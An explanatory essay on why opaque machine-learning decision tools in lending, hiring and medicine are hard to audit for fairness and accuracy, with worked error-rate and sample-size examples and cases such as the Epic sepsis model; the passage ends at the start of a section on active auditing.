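# Opaque machine-learning decision tools: why they are hard to audit for fairness and accuracy, and whether explanations remove the difficulty

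## What does an audit of a machine-learning decision tool check, and what can be hidden from it?

A machine-learning decision tool is a statistical model that learns from records of past cases and produces a score or label used in a decision about a person. Banks use such tools to sort loan applications, employers to sort résumés, hospitals to rank patients by risk, and public agencies to select benefit claims for investigation. In an audit, someone other than the tool's builder conducts a structured check of whether the tool meets a stated standard of accuracy or fairness. Many of these tools are harder to audit because they are opaque, meaning that the applicant, the official who signs the decision, and sometimes the engineer who built the model cannot know how the tool produced its result.

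Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warned that AI systems that screen job applicants can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. In her view, a résumé-scoring model must meet the same legal test as any older screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

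### From past cases to a decision

A lender that uses machine learning to assess personal loan applications, for example, might have records of several thousand earlier loans. Each record holds what the lender knew at the time (income, debts, length of employment, missed payments) and a label, added later, showing whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. In training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its predictions closely fit the labels. The lender then applies the trained model to new applicants, before anyone knows whether they will repay.

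*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes the typical product as a score with a threshold. A lending tool, for example, uses an applicant's details, x, to estimate the probability r(x) that she will repay. It approves the loan if r(x) is greater than a threshold t, which depends on the lender's costs. If a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default loses it $4,000, the lender breaks even on average when r(x) × 1,000 = (1 − r(x)) × 4,000, which gives a threshold of 0.8. An applicant who scores 0.74 is refused, although the model estimates that she will probably repay.

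Some firms send loan refusals automatically. In others, a loan officer sees the score and may overrule it, and it can be hard to tell how much of the decision is still the officer's. When New York City regulated automated hiring tools, it had to define how much influence a tool must have to be covered. The Rules of the City of New York, in *§ 5-300 Definitions*, cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions that people reached by other means. A tool is not covered if the recruiter gives its score the same weight as an interview.

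Someone also had to choose the label, the outcome the model learns to predict. Whether a loan was repaid is fairly clear, but a hiring model may learn from supervisors' ratings, and if it predicts those ratings well, it will reproduce any prejudice in them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that equal error rates do not help if the target is inadequate. An auditor who takes the label as given will miss this fault.

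Leaving race or sex out of the inputs also doesn't help much, because other inputs can carry the same information. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a slight statistical correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many such signals, and together they predict it rather well. An input that carries information about a protected trait without naming it is called a proxy. If a model would have used the trait, a version retrained without it will tend to rely on proxies and compute nearly the same thing. A lender can therefore truthfully state that race is not an input, even though its model may make nearly the same decisions as one that uses race.

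### What an auditor measures

Suppose an auditor runs the lender's tool on 200 loans that the lender granted under an earlier policy and whose outcomes are all on record. Half the borrowers belong to group A and half to group B, and the groups differ in a legally protected trait, such as race or sex. The counts below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, tool would approve | 72 | 48 | 120 |
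| Repaid, tool would refuse | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Defaulted, tool would approve | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Defaulted, tool would refuse | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The tool is right when it would approve someone who repaid or refuse someone who defaulted. That happens in 168 of 200 cases, an accuracy of 84%. Accuracy is exactly 84% within each group too, so an auditor who stopped here would report that the tool works equally well for every group.

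The two groups differ in the kinds of error the tool makes. A false negative, in this example, is a refusal of someone who would have repaid. The false negative rate is 8 out of 80 (10%) in group A and 12 out of 60 (20%) in group B, so creditworthy members of group B are twice as likely to be refused a loan. A false positive is an approval of someone who then defaults. The false positive rate is 8 out of 20 (40%) in group A and 4 out of 40 (10%) in group B. Both differences favour group A, because the tool is less likely to refuse its creditworthy members and more likely to approve those who will default. For the two groups together, the false negative rate is 14% and the false positive rate is 20%. Like the overall accuracy, these combined rates hide the differences between the groups.

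In credit work, it is common to label default, rather than repayment, as the positive class, which swaps the false positive and false negative rates. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this a frequent source of confusion. They also warn against using accuracy as a measure for rare events. A model that predicts "no fatal traffic accident" for every person in every year is nearly always right but useless for assessing anyone's risk.

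An audit can check whether the scores themselves are calibrated, which means that a fraction r of the people who receive a score of r repay. Since few people share exactly the same score, an auditor usually sorts scores into bands. Suppose the 132 borrowers above the threshold have an average score of 0.91 and the 68 below it an average of 0.29. Of the 132, 120 repaid (91%), and of the 68, 20 repaid (29%), so the scores look well calibrated over the whole sample. But they may not be calibrated within each group. Below the threshold, 8 of the 20 people in group A repaid (40%), compared with 12 of the 48 in group B (25%). If the average score in that band is 0.29 for both groups, it understates how often the low-scoring members of group A repay and somewhat overstates it for group B. Even calibration within each group would not show whether a particular person will repay, because a calibrated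 score of 0.74 means only that about three quarters of the people who receive it do.

The simplest fairness measures compare only approval rates. The tool would approve 80% of group A and 52% of group B. The demographic parity gap is the difference between these rates, 28 percentage points. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, 52/80, or 0.65. A seemingly stricter standard requires equal error rates. People who would repay must face the same risk of refusal (a false negative) in both groups, and people who would default must have the same chance of approval (a false positive). This tool fails that standard because the groups' false negative rates differ by 10 percentage points and their false positive rates by 30. Some auditors also count calibration by group as a fairness measure. When the groups' true repayment rates differ, as they do here (80% against 60%), a tool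 generally cannot meet all these standards at once.

An auditor can compute the gap and the impact ratio from decisions and group membership alone. Error rates and calibration also require outcomes, which do not exist for refused applicants. This is probably one reason hiring regulators have relied on the ratio.

Under US employment guidelines dating from 1978, as published in EEOC (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

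Dividing people by both sex and race can quickly leave an audit with very small groups. The Rules of the City of New York, in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, give the example of a résumé screener that selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, for an impact ratio of 0.979. The city also requires a breakdown by sex and race together, and there the screener selected 215 of 412 white men but 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. That ratio is 0.789, just under the 0.8 threshold, and selecting one more of those 17 women would have raised it to 0.90. The rules allow an auditor to leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, with a written justification. The example's calculation also excludes 250 people whose sex or race was unknown.

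In the city's example, the vendor gives the auditor selection records it has pooled from several employers, and the auditor divides one column by another without examining the screener itself. The required arithmetic does not measure whether the people selected could do the job, so a screener that picked résumés at random would easily pass, given enough applicants.

The four-fifths guideline may not last. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to withdraw the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 had found their approach inconsistent with the civil rights statute. National Law Review stressed that the statute's own provisions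 on disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but harm one group more than others, stay in force. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact but would lose the government's standard method for defending a selection procedure.

### Three sources of opacity

The measures so far cover how often the tool errs and for whom, but not how it reaches its decisions. In a 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why an outsider may be unable to find this out: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between the way machine learning works and the way people reason. The distinction has lasted because each source of opacity calls for a different remedy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the same idea to a newer list of obstacles to governing AI.

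Secrecy is the most familiar form of opacity. A vendor may treat its credit model as a trade secret, or an agency may withhold its fraud criteria so that fraudsters cannot work around them. The remedy is disclosure, either publicly or in confidence to an auditor or regulator.

Technical illiteracy remains a barrier after a tool's code is disclosed, because reading code is a specialised skill that most loan applicants, loan officers and judges do not have. Burrell's recommendations include wider teaching of coding and computational thinking, and code auditors who could vouch for a system on other people's behalf, according to Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* of the article. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers it an underappreciated part of Burrell's account that opacity depends partly on the user, so the same system can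 be transparent to one person and a black box to another.

Even experts cannot overcome this mismatch. Burrell describes it as one between optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation", a phrase that *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes in applying her scheme to medicine. Her example is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. It multiplies these by its weights, adds up the results, passes them through a hidden layer of intermediate units and produces a value for each digit from 0 to 9. A person explaining how she tells a 7 from an 8 would mention a horizontal bar, a diagonal stroke or a closed loop. The network does not divide the task that way. If an engineer draws the weights of the hidden units as pictures,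 they show mostly blotches that a person would not recognise as parts of a digit. Yet the network reads digits well, and each step is simple arithmetic that a person could check.

A lender can print out every weight in a credit model with hundreds of interacting inputs, but the printout will contain no reason of the sort an applicant could dispute. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* adds that a model can have so many weights and connections that someone competent to follow any single part may still be unable to interrogate the whole. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between not understanding how the finished model gets from an input to a prediction and not understanding how training produced that model. Full access to the learning process does not remove the second kind of ignorance.

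The natural remedy for the mismatch is to explain the model's behaviour in terms that people can use. Burrell also recommended simplifying models by keeping only the most important features and, according to the Virginia Tech summary, looking for discriminatory effects without considering how or why the model made its classifications. This last approach works around the model's opacity but does not reduce it.

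A single tool can be opaque in all these ways at once. If a vendor publishes its source code and weights, the tool is no longer secret, but most applicants will still not understand how it works.

### Levels of access, and what "transparent" can mean

How much an auditor can investigate depends on what the tool's builder or user lets her see. The usual terms for these levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines them for AI systems and adds two new ones.

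With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. For the loan tool, she could invent applications, vary the income or postcode, and record which ones the tool approves. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the activations of a network's inner units, which are the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. White-box access is full access to the model's workings, including the weights, the activations and the gradients, which show how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. It also allows the auditor to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" if the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters, a compromise meant to protect the owner from leaks.

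Their other new term, outside-the-box access, covers information about how people built and use the tool: source code, training data, documentation, deployment details, and the results of internal tests. This access is independent of white-box access. An auditor could have every weight of the credit model and still not know that its training data came from a single region, or that loan officers ignore its score for existing customers. She could also have all the paperwork but no way to run the model. The records that the New York vendor gives its auditor provide a small part of outside-the-box access and no black-box access.

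Access of any kind depends on permission, but a person who has access may still not understand what she finds. People often use the word "transparency" without distinguishing access from understanding. The term is clearer if reserved for the availability of usable information about a tool and the organisation behind it. That information covers much more than the model, including who is responsible for the tool, what data went into it, how often it errs and for whom, and how to appeal.

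An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its actual computation. The standard example is a traditional credit scorecard, which adds points for steady employment, deducts points for each missed payment, and approves anyone above a fixed total. An applicant could work out her own result by hand. If a lender keeps the scorecard secret, the model is still interpretable, but the lender is not transparent. Conversely, a company that publishes a large neural network with all its documentation is transparent, but the model is not interpretable.

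A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced after training by a separate method. The refused applicant might receive a letter stating that her ratio of debt to income counted most heavily against her. The method finds this by probing the model or examining its internals, and the model itself may remain as complicated as before. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity* lists interpretable methods and post-hoc techniques as separate lines of research. The applicant could read a scorecard's computation directly, but with a letter she depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what drove the output. If her postcode affected the score more than her ratio of debt to income did, the letter is unfaithful, even if it sounds reasonable.

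## If a tool's outputs can be tested, why does it matter that nobody understands it?

A lender could decline to explain its credit model and offer test results instead. If the model's errors on past loans were rare and spread evenly across groups, a regulator might see little use in an explanation of how it works. Philosophers of science had much the same dispute about computer simulations, and their arguments now appear in debates about decision tools.

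Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know every element of it that bears on whether to accept its result. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible to know them all. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line and decide which steps need defending, but a large simulation runs through too many steps for any person or team to follow.

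Opacity in this sense does not by itself make a tool's results doubtful. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disagreed about whether the user of a scientific instrument must know how it works to know that its readings are accurate.

### The argument from opacity

For a decision tool, the argument runs as follows:

1. An audit has to justify trust in decisions about people whom the tool has not yet scored.
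2. Good results on past cases justify that trust only if the tool relies on features that will go on predicting the outcome.
3. If the tool is opaque, nobody can check which features it relies on.
4. An audit of an opaque tool therefore cannot justify trust in its future decisions.

An audit must assess how a tool will perform on future cases. A lender, for example, already knows how last year's loans turned out and wants to use the tool on next year's applicants.

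Testers do not always need to know whether a tool relies on lasting features. If next year's applicants come from the same population as the test cases, and the relation between their details and repayment does not change, a large enough random sample will give a good estimate of the tool's error rate, whatever the tool does internally. This is true even of a model that predicts repayment from shoe size. The features matter when conditions change between testing and use, for example if a recession begins or the lender moves into a new region.

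A tool that has worked well in one setting can fail in another. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, for which engineers had reused a software module that worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded the largest value the module could store. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. More Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the fault, because the older rocket stayed within the limit. Engineers could have found it by checking the code against the new rocket's flight path, but only if they could read the code.

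Whether anyone can check what a tool relies on depends on what is hidden. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that a skilled user may have. Functional transparency is knowledge of the general rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data used. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, an engineer who can follow all the arithmetic in Burrell's digit-reading network still lacks functional transparency.

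Creel wants transparency partly because it helps people find artifacts, which are results that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted and that come from a fault in the system. Often people can verify a computed result only by more computing, so examining the process gives them a check they would otherwise lack. For instance, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages and found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. They discovered that the packages disagreed by comparing outputs, but to make them agree they had to examine details such as the accuracy of numerical integration.

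Unlike a cosmologist, a lender can check its predictions by waiting to see who repays. Creel's reason for wanting transparency is therefore weaker when someone can later compare a tool's predictions with what happened.

With these corrections, the argument supports trusting a tested tool only on cases that resemble the tested ones. An auditor who does not know what the tool relies on has trouble telling which differences between old and new cases matter.

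### Reliability without understanding

The best support for relying on testing without understanding comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it does. Theories have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not, so researchers stopped the trial early.

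Someone impressed by this history will trust good trial results more than a good explanation, and will object to any rule that keeps an accurate but opaque model out of hospitals. According to *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, critics have suggested that putting interpretability first may amount to a "lethal prejudice". The paper defends interpretability by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones. This is a serious practical concern because a tool helps nobody if doctors ignore it, but it does not show that their wariness is justified.

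The comparison with drugs also depends on how the tools are tested. A drug trial tests a fixed substance for a stated condition, usually against the existing treatment or a placebo, and the researchers try to record what happens to everyone who enrols. Accuracy on old hospital records is much weaker evidence, because it shows how well a model's scores match past outcomes, not whether patients do better when doctors use the scores. A vendor may also retrain its model, which is a little like changing the drug after the trial. Anyone who uses the history of medicine to defend opaque tools should therefore want trials before the tools go into use, approval only for the task tested, and further checks afterwards. Blackman, reviewing the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

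In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) turn the practical attitude into a theory they call computational reliabilism. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. Getting a good cup from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from an unreliable one, makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good. Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher can likewise be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even though she cannot follow its steps.

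They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree.
- **History.** Methods that have worked before earn credit, and those that have failed lose it.
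- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak evidence when it stands alone.

Goldman's theory does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Reliability that nobody knows about is useless for an audit, because a regulator could not tell a reliable credit model from a bad one. Durán and Formanek therefore add that a researcher who relies on a checking method must be able to give reasons for thinking that method reliable too. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* similarly argues that neither the people responsible for a system nor the public can simply assume that its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

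In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and applies it to a tool that ought to fail. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.954. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

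Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the original result was not just an effect of overfitting, in which a model memorises accidents of its training data. Later they retrained the network with a different architecture and got about the same accuracy. The classifier thus did well on held-out photographs and passed something close to a robustness analysis.

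Durán still judges it unreliable. The 2026 version of the theory considers technical performance alongside two other types of indicator, the tool's fit with established scientific knowledge and how it holds up to scrutiny by research communities and the public. Criminality is a social and legal category, and no accepted science connects it with the curve of a person's mouth.

Durán seems right to reject the classifier, but his reason gives considerable support to the argument from opacity. He relies on a judgement about which features could have a lasting connection with the outcome. That judgement is easy here because the network receives only faces. A credit model with several hundred inputs might rely mainly on sensible ones or mainly on absurd ones, and an auditor applying the same standard has to find out which.

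Humphreys later raised a different problem for reliabilism, which Durán describes in the 2025 article. A face-matching program that police use to place suspects at crime scenes might be right almost every time, then identify an innocent person. One error barely changes the success rate, yet Humphreys thinks it can be grave enough that the program should no longer count as reliable. Durán answers that such an error occurs when one of the indicators of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and proposes conditions for suspending or revising trust in the program. This keeps the theory consistent, but an auditor who has only an average accuracy figure will not foresee such errors.

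### Opaque people

If opacity disqualifies a credit model, it may disqualify the loan officer as well. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that people are often mistaken about their own motives and come up with reasons afterwards. They quote a researcher who believes that much human decision-making depends on the first few seconds, so a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed young applicant than for a dishevelled one. The officer would probably record a reason such as income, not the applicant's appearance.

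Zerilli and colleagues argue that algorithms are being held to a higher standard of explanation than people are. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that judges and officials do not have to explain how their own brains work, and that a few sentences of ordinary reasons are usually enough. They support a right to explanation of algorithmic decisions, provided the explanation is of that ordinary kind.

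They also think that bias is often easier to correct in a machine. Evidence may do little to change a person's racial prejudice, but a face recognition system that fails on Asian faces may need only a more representative training set. They accept that this does not work when the data accurately record prejudiced human practice.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI systems may be as transparent as people but still defends higher transparency standards for them. Human opacity is much the same from one person to the next and has changed little over time, whereas AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and change quickly. A bank has a fair idea of how loan officers go wrong, but it has no comparable experience to rule out a model treating the typeface of a scanned payslip as a sign of creditworthiness. Hill also fears that AI will discriminate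 in new and better hidden ways, but supports this with theoretical work and gives no actual case. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher transparency standards for algorithms in two specific kinds of situation.

Hill's reply is persuasive about unfamiliar errors, but a bank that rejects an opaque model still has to give the decision to someone, and that person may do worse. The comparison can show only that opacity is no automatic reason to prefer the loan officer. To choose between them, the bank needs evidence about how often each errs and for whom. An auditor can gather some of that evidence more easily from a model, because she can submit the same application thousands of times with small changes, and the model will not get tired or guess what she is looking for. However, a fault in a widely sold model affects applicants at every bank that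 bought it, while one officer's bad habit affects only the files that officer handles.

### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic Systems, whose software 56% of US hospitals and health systems used at the time, offered a model that warned staff which patients were at risk. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, which means that when they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time.

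The alerts were not much use either. The model flagged nearly a fifth of all patients, and only 12% of those went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight people to find one case. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. By rough arithmetic, the model flagged about 2 of the 7 patients in every 100 who had sepsis, and missed around two thirds of cases.

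Singh traced the discrepancy to how Epic developed the model. Epic took its labels from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The labels therefore left out cases that clinicians missed and dated the rest from when clinicians noticed them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted, when a warning would be too late to help. The two sides disagreed about what counted as sepsis and when it began, but Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

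Hospitals could not inspect this tool because it was proprietary, not because it was too complicated to understand. Healthcare IT News describes it as a penalised logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of learned model. It adds up weighted inputs, much as a credit scorecard does, and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small to limit overfitting.

The researchers measured the failure from scores and patient records, which supports the case for testing. But they found it only by using a different label from Epic's. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and testing it on another million with the same labels would presumably have overstated its accuracy just as much. A list of the model's weights would not have shown how Epic defined the onset of sepsis either. A hospital that knew the definition could have suspected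 the problem before it installed the model.

### Shortcuts

Some models reach the right answer by an easier method than their builders intended, which researchers call shortcut learning. The model relies on a feature that accompanies the correct label in the training data but isn't reliably connected with it elsewhere. In a well-known example that Durán recounts, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves partly by whether there was snow in the background, and it misclassified a husky standing in snow as a wolf.

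DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that X-ray classifiers can learn shortcuts specific to particular hospitals. Ordinary testing can miss these shortcuts. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, where 800 of the patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 100 do. Each hospital prints its own marker in the corner of the image. A model that uses only the marker, classifying every image from A as pneumonia and none from B, will be right on 800 images from A and 900 from B, an accuracy of 85%, without having learned anything about lungs. If the developer sets aside a random fifth of the images for testing, the model will again score about 85%, because the test images carry the same markers in the same proportions.

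Separate results for each hospital would reveal the problem. At A, the model raises a false alarm for all 200 healthy patients. At B, it misses all 100 sick patients, although its accuracy there is 90%. An auditor could discover the problem without looking inside the model, and so could a third hospital that tried it on its own patients.

Such a check would miss other shortcuts. Suppose every hospital uses portable machines to X-ray patients too weak to leave their beds, and these machines leave a recognisable trace in the image. A model that uses this trace to predict pneumonia will do fairly well wherever it is tested, because weak patients are more likely to have pneumonia. Its performance will drop when a hospital starts using portable machines for routine checks. An auditor could catch the fault in advance by comparing sick and healthy patients X-rayed on the same type of machine, but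 she would first have to suspect that the model was relying on the machine type.

The argument from opacity is strongest here. She cannot try every comparison, since thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion possible subgroups, and the attribute that matters may not be in the records. Even a rough indication of which part of the image affected the score would help her choose which comparisons to test, though she would still have to run the tests.

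### Outcomes that nobody recorded

An auditor can test a new lending tool only on applicants who were previously approved, because refused applicants have no outcomes on record, a problem known as selective labels.

Suppose loan officers received 1,000 applications, granted 600 and refused 400. A new tool would approve 500 of the 600 borrowers, and 450 of those 500 (90%) repaid. But the tool would also approve 100 of the applicants whom the officers refused, and nobody knows how many of them would have repaid. If none would, the repayment rate among all 600 people the tool approves is 450/600, or 75%. If all would, it is 550/600, or 92%. If the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default, the result could be anything from a loss of $150,000 to a profit of $350,000. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would not narrow the range of repayment rates.

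The lender could assume that the refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as borrowers with similar records. This is reasonable if the officers used only the information in those records. If an officer turned someone down because she had heard that his employer was about to close, the assumption is too optimistic, and nothing in the data will show it. If prejudice led the officers to demand more of group B, they will have refused some of its members who would have repaid, and an auditor who computes the false negative rate for group B will have no record of those people.

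To find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a lender needs new evidence, because even full knowledge of the tool would not reveal the outcomes of loans that nobody made. The lender could grant loans to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, and accept the losses. If it assigns applications to officers at random, it could also look at the files of the most lenient officers, who will have approved some people their colleagues would have refused.

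In other cases everyone has a recorded outcome, but it measures the wrong thing. Creel discusses the risk scores that US courts use in bail and sentencing decisions, which often draw on a defendant's prior arrests to estimate the chance of reoffending. Where police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the arrest data bias the score. If the model is also trained to predict arrests, it has the same fault as a hiring model trained on prejudiced ratings. Creel observes that examining the algorithm or the code would not reveal the problem. To find it, a person has to know how the police collected the data and what the software does with them.

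### Where better testing would have been enough

Better testing was enough to expose the problem with the sepsis model, and it would be enough for the hospital markers, because the true outcomes existed in both cases and someone only had to make the right comparison. Testing could not settle the loan example or the arrest scores without information about how the records were created, and the loan example would also need new outcomes. None of these four cases requires anyone to follow a model's computation. The portable X-ray machine is different, because an auditor with no idea what the model relies on would be unlikely to think of the test that exposes the problem.

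A case that Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 supports both sides. A neural network predicted the risk of death from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as safer than other patients. More of them survived because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed treatment most would have given these patients low priority. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read, which let them correct the weight given to asthma.

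A defender of testing can correctly reply that the network's forecast was accurate. Under the care that hospitals then provided, asthmatic patients were less likely to die, and a test on further records would have confirmed it. The error would lie in using a forecast of deaths under existing treatment to decide who should get that treatment. A hospital that had thought carefully about its data might have seen the danger without examining how the model worked. Still, a readable model shows the odd result about asthma to a doctor who knows the reason for it, while a doctor with only the network's accuracy figures would have had to think of asthma herself.

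## How much can an auditor establish by querying the tool from outside?

An auditor with black-box access to a lender's credit model can measure its demographic parity gap, the difference in approval rates between groups, by submitting applications. She doesn't have to wait to see who repays. The applications need to resemble those the lender really receives, because the same model can produce a large gap among one set of applicants and a small one among another. She can use statistics to work out how many to submit.

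### The sample-size calculation

Suppose she draws m people at random from group A and n from group B, and the model approves a fraction a of those from A and b of those from B. Her estimate of the gap is a − b. At 95% confidence, its margin of error is about

1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/m + b(1 − b)/n )

The expression under the root is the variance of the estimate. About 95% of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The invented loan audit from earlier had 100 people in each group and approval rates of 80% and 52%. The measured gap is 28 points with a margin of error of 12.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 41 points.

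To plan an audit, she can solve the formula for the number of people. When both rates are near one half, a(1 − a) and b(1 − b) take their largest value, 0.25. With n people in each group, this gives

n = 0.5 × (1.96 / margin)²

A margin of 5 percentage points requires n = 0.5 × 39.2², or about 770 people per group. A margin of 2 points requires 0.5 × 98², or about 4,800, so making the estimate 2.5 times as precise takes 6.25 times as many people.

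When selection rates are far from one half, an auditor needs fewer people for the same margin of error, but smaller gaps then matter. If an employer selects 10% of the most selected group, an impact ratio of 0.8 means it selects 8% of the other group, a gap of only 2 points. An estimate to within 5 points is useless for detecting a gap that small. About 1,600 people per group would reduce the margin to 2 points, which is still as large as the gap.

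If group B makes up 3% of the people an auditor samples at random, she needs about 25,600 draws to obtain 770 of its members. If she wants to measure only the gap between groups A and B, about 13,200 draws give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. That sample includes only some 400 members of group B, but it is large enough to measure group A almost exactly. If her list records group membership, she can instead pick 770 people from each group and submit only those. An auditor who works from an employer's past selection records can't choose her sample this way, because she has only the people who applied.

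### Many groups and many jobs

The résumé screener in New York City's example selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. That figure is exact for those 17 people, but it is very weak evidence of how the screener treats such women in general. A standard confidence interval for small samples puts the underlying selection rate between 22% and 64%, so the impact ratio against white men could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2. These women were about 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor would need about 116,000 random draws to find 770 of them.

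With several groups, an auditor may want to measure the largest gap between any two, which is how *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) defines unfairness. The number of people needed to estimate it directly grows in proportion to the number of groups. Two sexes and seven racial categories make 14 groups, so an auditor who needs 770 people in each needs nearly 10,800 in total.

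That is still too few, because 14 groups make 91 pairs. If each of the 91 estimates has a 5% chance of being off by more than its margin of error, about four or five probably will be. The largest estimated gap is also likely to be an overestimate, because chance helped make it the largest. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 91 comparisons, which raises the number needed to about 2,400 people per group, or 33,000 in all.

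Many hiring tools are harder to audit because they score each CV against a particular job description. A screener may treat men and women alike for accounting jobs but differently for warehouse management jobs. Auditing 200 jobs separately, with two groups and a 5-point margin of error, would take over 300,000 submissions.

Pooling the jobs saves work, but it can hide a gap between the sexes or produce one that exists in neither job. If a tool favours men by 20 points for one job and women by 20 points for another, and applicants of each sex split evenly between the jobs, the pooled gap is zero. Suppose instead that the tool selects 60% of applicants for the first job and 20% for the second, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men apply for the first job and 80 of 100 women for the second, the pooled rates are 52% for men and 28% for women, an impact ratio of 0.54.

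### Choosing queries with knowledge of the model

Random sampling doesn't use what an auditor may know about the kind of model she is testing. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) investigated when such knowledge can reduce the number of queries needed.

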